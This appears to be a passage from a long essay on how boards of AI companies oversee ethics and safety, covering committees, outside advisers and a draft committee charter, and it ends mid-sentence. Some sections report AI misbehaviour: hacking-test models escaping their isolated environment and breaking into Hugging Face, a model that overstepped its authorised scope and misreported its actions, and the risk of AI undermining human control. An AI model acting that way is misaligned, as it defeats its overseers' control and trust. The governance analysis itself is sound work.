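Enoch seems right about a single decision, since people who might die in an epidemic have little reason to care about the moral worth of a director's vote. But boards make a series of decisions. If an ethicist tells the board to reject the medicine model, and management returns six months later with a model with half the risk, directors who never understood the objection can't tell whether it still applies. They also have to explain their decisions to staff and stockholders, and "the ethicist told us" is a poor explanation. Delaware law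 protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, but it leaves the decision with the directors, and it's unclear whether a judge would treat moral judgments as a matter of expert competence.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the people with the best moral judgment might be nurses or judges instead of ethicists. Directors should ask ethicists for arguments and treat their verdicts as evidence. If an adviser with a good record is sure that a launch is wrong and the directors can't see why, they have good reason to wait for a better explanation, as long as a delay would do little harm.

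### Recruiting Paul Christiano

Instead of deferring to an expert, a board can appoint one as a director. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, announced that Paul Christiano had joined its own board. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He sits on the foundation's safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

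Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which he called subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He reasoned that AI systems may soon automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. He also wrote that companies train these systems to get as much reward as possible, which could lead them to undermine human control. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

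Christiano's career gives other directors good reason to take his 4% estimate seriously, although experts disagree widely about such numbers. It gives them less reason to accept his view of how much risk is acceptable, and his statement doesn't name a level. A board that recruits a safety researcher gets someone who can challenge management's forecasts and recognise a weak test. The board still needs to discuss whether a 1% risk would be acceptable, and a former hospital director might contribute as much to that discussion as Christiano does.

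Good moral judgment is also hard for recruiters to identify. They can more easily check whether a candidate is willing to disagree, because public disagreement leaves a record. In its announcement, the foundation called Christiano "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards and said that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

But in the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the version Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community. By joining OpenAI, the critic said, Christiano was committing himself not to speak honestly about them. Another pointed out that he had presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it in public. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard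 agreement and hadn't discussed it publicly. He also said that he didn't own OpenAI equity, either then or when he joined the government. One commenter counted his silence about the agreement as evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable.

The silence is a fair concern, because a director who can't criticise the company in public has lost one of the few ways to put outside pressure on it. On the other hand, Christiano has no shares to protect and has already left OpenAI once. Another commenter defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up speaking freely in public, while others stay outside so they can still do so. That is reasonable as long as the people inside can affect decisions. By one commenter's count, nine people sat on both of OpenAI's boards and two, including Christiano, sat only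 on the foundation's. If that is right, he has one of eleven votes on the foundation's board and needs at least five colleagues to win a vote of the full board.

### Philosophers on the staff

Some developers already employ philosophers. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, leads the team at Anthropic that shapes Claude's character, and she co-wrote the model's 84-page constitution, according to Observer. Iason Gabriel works on ethics and value alignment at Google DeepMind. Both probably have more influence on how AI models behave than most directors do, because they help settle moral questions long before anyone presents a launch to the board.

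But they advise staff, not directors, so their views normally reach the board through management, which can leave out an objection to its own plan. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set the terms of the oversight. A board is in that position if it relies on management to summarise the views of the company's philosophers. EqualAI recommends confidential sessions without management, in which directors can talk openly about AI. Directors could invite the philosophers to such a session before a major launch and ask what they would change about it. The philosophers may still hesitate to criticise their employer's plan, so the board should also protect them from retaliation.

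Askell expects Claude to eventually become a much better philosopher than she is. Directors might then be tempted to defer to it, but they would find its moral judgment as hard to check as a human ethicist's. They would also have to remember who trained it, especially if they asked it whether the company may run two million threatening conversations with a similar model.

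## Ethics and safety committees of the board

An ethics committee is a group of directors assigned to consider ethical questions. Even well-trained directors have little time for these questions at full board meetings. A board of nine that meets six times a year for four hours each time has 24 hours for everything, including pay, lawsuits and acquisitions. If three of those directors also met for three hours every month, they could spend 36 hours a year on ethical questions alone. The closest existing equivalent at OpenAI and Anthropic is a safety committee.

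Boards already have committees that deal with danger and misconduct, and companies have staff who review projects. Each group would approach the medicine-design model differently:

| Body | Members | What they would ask about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Independent directors | Are the accounts accurate, and do the company's controls work as management claims? |
| Risk committee | Directors | Is the chance of an epidemic within the limit the board has set? |
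| Ethics committee | Directors | Is that limit right, and did the people who would bear the risk have any say? |
| Management review body | Staff | Does the launch follow company policy? |

A company doesn't need four separate groups. A risk committee can take on the ethical questions if its charter includes them, but otherwise its members will probably accept the risk limit without questioning it.

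### Review bodies inside management

A management review body is a group of staff that reviews projects and reports to executives. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes Microsoft's Aether committee, which had about 20 members, advised the company's leadership on AI and invited engineers to its working groups. It also describes a review committee at DeepMind that helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. By 2025 Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. IBM's AI Ethics Board is made up of staff, not directors. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that she co-chaired it.

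Internal review groups hear about projects months before a board does, and their members know who to ask for the real test results. But executives can dissolve these groups, and members who argue against a profitable product are criticising their own bosses. Schuett and colleagues note that such a group has little legal power and depends on good relations with management or the board. A board's ethics committee should hear from these reviewers, and from the company's philosophers, without an executive in the room.

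### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues identify five choices that affect how much an ethics board can reduce risk: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They were considering outside bodies and groups of employees, but most of their analysis also applies to a committee of directors.

An ethics and safety committee could advise the board, oversee releases, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive complaints from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases gives the committee influence while the company can still prevent harm from a particular model. But if it first hears of a model a week before launch, it will face a sales team that has already made promises. Advising on research priorities and partnerships happens earlier and covers more of the moral questions, though advice is easier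 to ignore.

An ethics or safety committee's legal structure determines whether anyone has to obey it. An outside body can bind the company through a contract, but if the company breaks the contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for the breach. A group of employees can rarely bind anyone. A committee of directors is in a better position, because Delaware law lets a board delegate much of its authority to the committee, whose orders then bind management without a contract. But the board can usually take that authority back at its next meeting.

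Choosing the members may matter most. Schuett and colleagues recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and say that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. They found that most existing bodies had between 10 and 20 members. A committee of directors usually has three to five, so one member with a conflict of interest does more damage. Its members also have other jobs, and someone who gives the committee two hours a week has time to question a risk assessment but not to carry one out.

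Voting rules help determine whether a launch goes ahead when committee members disagree. An even split holds up a launch that needs the committee's approval, but lets a launch proceed if the committee only has the power to object, as with a tied vote of the full board. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority can bias a body towards inaction, and for a committee that can only object, inaction means letting every launch proceed. The same problem arises if only management can call an emergency meeting.

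Last, the board chooses what money, information and outside help the committee gets. Management can withhold a bad result or bury it in a long document, even without meaning to. In 2015, a presentation to the risk committee of the bank Wells Fargo left directors thinking that about 230 employees had lost their jobs for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The board learned the true figure, about 5,300, only from the bank's settlements with regulators in September 2016, according to the independent directors' 2017 investigation report. The committee was discussing the right subject, but its members relied on the managers they were supposed to oversee for this figure.

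### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

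The committee's present powers come from the October 2025 restructuring, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that appoints the company's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and gets the same information as its directors. Delaware's attorney general also required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company separately agreed to set up its own audit and risk committee.

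A release at OpenAI can therefore go through three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a management review body, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes this rule to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.
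3. The Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

The last of these powers is unusually strong because Kolter's committee can decide that a model's remaining danger is too great even if the model has passed every test. That is a moral judgment as much as a technical one. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the arrangement is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role."

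The legal structure of OpenAI's safety committee combines two of the forms that Schuett and colleagues discuss. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit, which is separate from the company, and a contract between the two organisations gives them what the California Attorney General calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so OpenAI can't weaken it without the attorney general knowing. The nonprofit may be reluctant to enforce the contract, though, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be enforcing it against themselves.

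OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that tracks the restructuring, so outsiders could not tell which decisions count as "safety and security", or whether a launch needs the committee's consent or can proceed unless the committee objects. The group also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

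The directors could fix the shortage of staff themselves. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee has no staff, the board may not have asked for any.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony deserves some weight, since the committee's power might have existed only on paper. But he didn't say which models were delayed or for how long. A two-day delay to finish a report would be weak evidence of what the committee would do if it opposed a launch worth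 billions of dollars.

### Anthropic's committee and the White House Accord

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL. Liddell is a former White House official. Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience prepares him well to weigh benefits against harms, though drug companies test their products on people who have consented, and a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale.

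With two members, the committee has a majority only when both agree. Its influence therefore depends heavily on what happens when they disagree, and on whether the committee can stop anything once both members want to. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving Anthropic's board the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

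Other companies may soon have similar committees. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor to assess it. An independent committee of the board should then receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes whatever they find. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

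The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January. A committee that meets in January may thus be reviewing standards that are only days old, with an auditor hired only weeks earlier. At that first meeting, the committee can establish who reports to whom, but it can't yet tell whether the controls work.

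### Whether any of these committees covers ethics

All three mandates mainly concern hazards. The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that enter computer systems they shouldn't. OpenAI's committee deals with "safety and security", and Anthropic's, judging by its name, deals with much the same subject.

These are moral subjects too, because somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. But a committee could do everything the accord requires without considering whether a company may wrong an AI system, or what "the benefit of humanity" means. With Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, for example, a safety committee would want to know whether the selected customers could keep the model secure. A mandate limited to hazards would not lead its members to ask whether smaller competitors had been treated fairly.

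Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes oversight of responsible AI by the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee's broad mandate lets directors consider fairness or effects on society without first describing them as hazards. But they also oversee climate policy and much else, so they may have little time for any one question.

The rule that OpenAI's committee may consider only the mission could let it widen its work, since members could reasonably ask who gains from a release and who bears the risk. They would have more trouble justifying a review of the campaign model, because management could argue that a lawful product with no technical fault is outside the committee's responsibilities. A company that wants directors to consider such cases should write them into the committee's charter.

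### The committee's part in the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There had been warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's own responders connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.

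When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said its review would run "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". That statement documents the committee's role after the attack, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told its members about the earlier warnings, or whether they had any part in the decision to resume. The duty of oversight depends on what reaches the directors. If the warnings never reached Kolter, he could not have used the power to halt a release in response to them.

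OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. The company had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company held back a larger training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements.

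Part-time directors can't be responsible for halting a training run. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. A board committee could hardly assemble a quorum in that time. Directors are better suited to deciding whether to restart, since that decision can wait a few days and the staff who want to resume their experiment are under pressure to approve it.

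OpenAI also had less written guidance for this decision than for any other. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, so the company had to devise them when it needed them. Judging whether new safeguards are good enough is the kind of decision the committee exists to make. In September the group was still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority.

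Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that never oversteps may also give up as soon as a task gets difficult. Whoever set the bar decided how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in return for a more persistent assistant, which is partly a moral question.

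Jain's explanation covers the model's behaviour but not who made the decision. The committee might have demanded it, approved it or learned of it afterwards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company shouldn't have such a choice to make. The pauses and the cancelled release are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give something up for safety, but management might have done the same without a committee, so these actions don't yet show that the committee makes a difference.

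### Evidence from other companies and industries

Researchers have examined AI companies' written policies more closely than their committees. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria in four areas, including risk governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. These scores measure what the policies say, and companies may not follow them. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. Setting such a limit would be a sensible first task for a committee, since it can't enforce one that doesn't exist.

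Some evidence from banks suggests that oversight by directors can reduce risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was senior and well paid compared with other executives, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. The index combines measures of the committee and the officer, so it doesn't isolate the committee's effect. Cautious banks may also simply prefer both strong risk management and low risk.

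Environmental committees have a worse record. Pascual Berrone and Luis Gomez-Mejia studied 469 American companies in *Environmental Performance and Executive Compensation* (2009). They found that companies with a board environmental committee did not reward their chief executives for good environmental performance any more than companies without one, and concluded that the committees were largely symbolic. In *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (2013), Michelle Rodrigue, Michel Magnan and Charles Cho similarly found no substantive effect on pollution prevention or regulatory compliance.

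One plausible reason for the difference is that a bank's risk committee protects the bank's own money. Pollution mostly harms other people, so a committee that takes it seriously is asking the company to pay for somebody else's benefit. An ethics committee at an AI company would be asking for the same thing whenever the people at risk aren't customers or investors. It would need more formal power than a bank's risk committee to have the same influence.

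Boeing's experience suggests that even a committee with an obvious purpose can fall short. The company's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. It created one in 2019, after the crashes. Stockholders sued the directors, and in 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the case go ahead, partly because the board had not had such a committee earlier. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but it evidently hadn't made sure that news of poor work in the factory reached people who would act on it.

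### A draft charter

A committee's charter should settle in advance the points that management would otherwise decide under pressure. Its core could read as follows:

1. **Referral.** Management must bring a decision to the committee at least 30 days before acting if a credible forecast includes a risk of mass death, if the people who may be harmed are not the people who will benefit, if a test could seriously harm an AI system that has moral status, or if a release would give a few customers great power over others. Any two directors, or the head of safety, may refer any other decision.
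2. **Access.** Members may read any test result, forecast or incident report in its original form and speak to any employee alone. Management must tell the chair about a serious incident within 24 hours. Nobody may punish an employee for answering the committee's questions.
3. **Advisers.** The committee hires and dismisses its own staff, engineers, lawyers and ethicists. The board sets its budget a year ahead, and management may not reduce it.
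4. **Stopping.** A majority of the committee may halt a release or a training run for up to 30 days. If the vote is tied, the release waits for the same period. The full board may end a halt early by a two-thirds vote with written reasons. After a safety pause, training resumes only with the committee's consent.
5. **Reporting.** The committee sends the full board the strongest arguments on each side and every member's vote. Once a year it publishes the number of decisions it reviewed, delayed and halted.

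The referral clause would catch the cases that a safety mandate can miss. The campaign model qualifies because the voters it manipulates gain nothing from it. The experiment with two million threatening conversations also qualifies, whether or not anyone believes the model can suffer. Management could still argue that some cases don't qualify, so two directors or the head of safety can refer a case anyway.

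Audit committees offer a precedent for some of an ethics committee's powers. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has required listed companies to let their audit committees hire advisers at the company's expense and receive confidential complaints from employees. An ethics committee should have these powers too, because the possibility that AI could help cause an epidemic deserves at least as much scrutiny as a false balance sheet.

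The halt has a time limit because delay can also lead to deaths. If a medical AI model would save 50,000 lives in its first year, holding it back for 30 days could result in about 4,100 deaths. Three or four directors should not have the power to keep such a model from patients indefinitely without persuading anyone else. Under the limit, the committee has to make its case to the full board within a month.

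Publishing the number of times the committee halted a project would have answered some of the questions about OpenAI without revealing any secrets. It could also tempt committee members to halt something each year to look useful, or management to withdraw doubtful projects before the committee can halt them. Both problems seem less harmful than leaving outsiders unable to check how the committee uses its power.

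### Whether the other directors will stop thinking

The strongest argument against a committee is that it gives everyone else an excuse to think less carefully about ethics and safety. Schuett and colleagues make a similar argument about staff, who may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes. Directors have the same temptation, and Delaware law adds to it by protecting directors who rely in good faith on a board committee, as it protects those who rely on experts. A director who finds the moral status of AI systems baffling can vote with the committee and feel that she has done her job.

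The earlier experiments on the value of dissent in groups give this worry some support. When three respected colleagues make a unanimous recommendation, the rest of the board tends to agree with them before the discussion starts.

Without a committee, however, directors won't necessarily think harder about these questions. They are more likely to approve a summary from management on an agenda with ten other items. The draft charter reduces the danger that they defer to the committee by letting it block a decision for a month but requiring the full board to vote on every referred decision. If directors outside the committee write down their votes before they see the committee's, the chair can also tell whether they have read the papers.

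A board as small as Anthropic's, which has seven directors, could instead have its committee collect the evidence, question the staff and hire the critics, then leave the moral question to the full board. This would take more of everyone's time, but if a launch puts millions of people at risk, each director should spend an afternoon considering it because all of them will be answerable for it.

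## Outside advisory bodies

An ethics committee can draw only on the board's members, and few boards include a theologian, a suicide researcher or someone who thinks the company shouldn't exist. Directors can hear from such people through an advisory body, whose members are not directors and whose opinions do not bind the company. Meta has gone further and agreed to obey an outside group on certain questions.

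| Form | Example | What the company owes the outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One-off consultation | Anthropic's meetings with clergy and philosophers | Nothing beyond the conversation |
| Standing council | OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Regular meetings, but no duty to follow the advice |
| Outside body with binding rulings | Meta's Oversight Board | Obedience on some questions and a public answer on the rest |

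Outsiders can notice things that staff miss. Anthropic's philosopher Amanda Askell told W Magazine that someone had pointed out that Claude is overly cautious about religion when people talk about grief, though many religious people would find it helpful to have their tradition acknowledged. A test for harmful answers would probably have missed this.

Outside advisers can also disagree with a company at less personal risk. An employee who says that the company's product will hurt people may lose her salary and shares, but a professor who says so keeps her university post. The professor is less free if the company funds her research or makes her sign a confidentiality agreement. If advisers can publish their reasons, later directors have a record that management didn't write. Directors should still treat advisers' opinions as evidence, as they would an ethicist's.

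### Geron and the moral status of embryos

In the late 1990s Geron, a biotechnology company in California, funded research at three universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Researchers obtained the cells by destroying embryos a few days old, and Geron's managers expected a public fight. In 1998 Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research and development, set up an Ethics Advisory Board to evaluate the work's methods and goals (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004, *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*).

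The advisers put the moral status of the embryo, a question no experiment could settle, first on their list of moral questions, according to *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, a 2004 report by the President's Council on Bioethics. In *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues (1999) announced the advisers' unanimous judgment that scientists could do the research ethically under certain conditions. Couples had to consent to the use of embryos left over from fertility treatment, nobody could use the work to clone a baby, and an independent ethics board had to approve all such research.

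Geron went ahead as it had always planned, so nobody learned what it would have done if the advisers had refused. It might well have ignored them, since scientists it funded had announced the first human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, four months before the advisers' opinion appeared in print. But the advisers published their reasons in an ethics journal, so opponents could criticize their reasoning and anyone could hold Geron to their conditions.

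Okarma was in an awkward position because he ran the research, set up the group that judged it and later assessed how well that group had worked. By then Geron had bought a business that could clone animals, so it faced harder questions than its advisers had answered.

Geron tested a stem-cell treatment on patients, then abruptly dropped its stem-cell programmes in November 2011, blaming a shortage of money. A commentary listed in The Hastings Center's *Ethics and Stem Cells* discusses what this meant for the people in the trial. The advisers' 1999 conditions covered how the research should begin but not what Geron would owe its patients if it stopped.

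### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Eight outsiders were to meet four times that year and advise on hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. They included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and one council member resigned. Google closed the council little more than a week after the announcement, before it had met.

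The employees had a reasonable complaint, since facial recognition can harm the groups James had spoken against. But a council that advises on technology for everyone will have to include some people the staff dislike. Askell told W Magazine that she hopes to consult the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then other countries. Google had picked the council's members privately, with no published rule, so it could not explain James's inclusion when people asked.

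Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more productive council for a while. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board began work in 2018. In its first report, in 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Axon agreed not to sell the feature.

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. A majority of Axon's ethics board had recently voted against even a limited trial of such drones with police, and nobody had consulted the board about schools. The board objected in public, and Axon paused the project within days. Nine of the 11 members resigned anyway, saying they had lost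 faith in the company.

Axon's promise on face recognition didn't last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Better technology might justify the change, but most of the people who gave the original advice had left and could no longer question the decision from inside.

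### OpenAI's council and erotica for adults

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Most of the members study mental health or how young people use technology. OpenAI had already consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to word a message to the parents of a teenager in distress.

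Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that all eight council members warned against the plan in January 2026. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One of them, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company kept working on the feature.

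The warning about minors was the easier one to check. OpenAI's age-checking system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts weekly underage users at 100 million, so that error rate could have let in 12 million of them.

OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The council's influence on that decision is unclear. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) mentions concerns from employees and investors but not from the council, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) credits investors and internal teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers but suggests that the investors may have been decisive,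 because they saw little profit in the product and a large risk to the company's reputation. Engineers were also struggling to stop the model from producing illegal scenes.

There is one sign that the council's advice influenced OpenAI. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Attachment was the council's main concern, and investors worried about the company's reputation would have had less reason to ask for such research. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). By June, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members instead of eight, without explanation.

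That September OpenAI also announced a group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and sharing mathematical results and on professional standards. WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) reports that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton will host the group, and that its formation followed an open letter from mathematicians who objected to using open problems as an AI benchmark. An outside host makes it harder for OpenAI to close the group quietly, but the company can still ignore the group's advice.

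### Anthropic's meetings with clergy and philosophers

Anthropic has mostly consulted outsiders without forming a council. Before it published Claude's constitution, it took comments from philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes later meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that he thought people at the company had realised their power was outstripping their "in-house wisdom". The priest Brendan McGuire and the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who took part in a meeting with Christian leaders, came away convinced that the company's interest was genuine, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's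 moral and spiritual behavior*.

At least one conversation led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to go against her own values. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before a consequential action, and it misbehaved markedly less on several tests when researchers built the tool into its decision process. The researchers don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to get it. The tests were Anthropic's own, and when it described the experiment in May, it promised further results but had not yet published them.

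In July 2026 Anthropic invited the public to send in their hardest questions about AI. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* includes the company's promise to publicly track and report the actions it takes in response, and to be clear about where it might fall short. The text ends with credits for an advertising agency and a film director. The promise may still be sincere even though it is part of an advertisement, and it is specific enough for critics to check in a year.

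Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical in May. He said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that these will always influence even people who mean well (Olah, 2026, *Address by Christopher Olah*). If he is right, friendly conversations are not enough, because the same incentives will affect which suggestions the company takes up. Reminding Claude of its values costs Anthropic almost nothing. Nobody has reported the clergy requesting and getting something expensive, such as a year's delay to a model.

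### Does the advice reach the directors?

Very little outside advice seems to reach the boards, as far as outsiders can tell. Okarma was acting as an executive when he set up Geron's group. OpenAI introduced its council to "the teams they will be working with and advising", and its announcement doesn't mention directors. Anthropic hopes that its conversations will inform Claude's constitution, training and tests, which its staff work on. Its campaign to collect hard questions from the public mentions the trust that elects some of the company's directors, but not any plan to pass the questions on to the trust or the board.

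This arrangement is right for many subjects. The people who write alerts for parents need a psychologist's advice more than the directors do. But under their duty of oversight, directors are expected to receive reports such as a unanimous warning that a product may contribute to suicides. If the council writes only to the product team, the manager whose launch it opposes may decide whether the board hears the warning.

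A board can fix this without giving anyone new powers. It can read the council's opinions in full and meet the council's chair without executives present, as it can with the company's own philosophers. It can also require management to report any advice it decides not to follow. OpenAI's directors may already do some of these things in private, in which case the company would lose little by telling the public.

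### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company announced in 2018 and launched over the next two years, is a group of outside lawyers, journalists, former politicians and others who hear appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is not a board of directors. When it rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta may refuse as long as it replies in public within 60 days, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

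Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a separate trust. Meta's *Key Highlights* (2022) records a payment of $150 million for three years. A further $30 million extended the funding through 2027, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more.

A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's power to issue binding rulings and its power to make recommendations. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. The Board ruled that the video had to come down, and Meta removed it. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta refused, as the arrangement allowed. The refusal mattered far more than the ruling because Hun Sen could keep posting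 to millions of followers.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, roughly 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part by the Board's own count. The Oversight Board's figures for August 2025 support a less flattering description:

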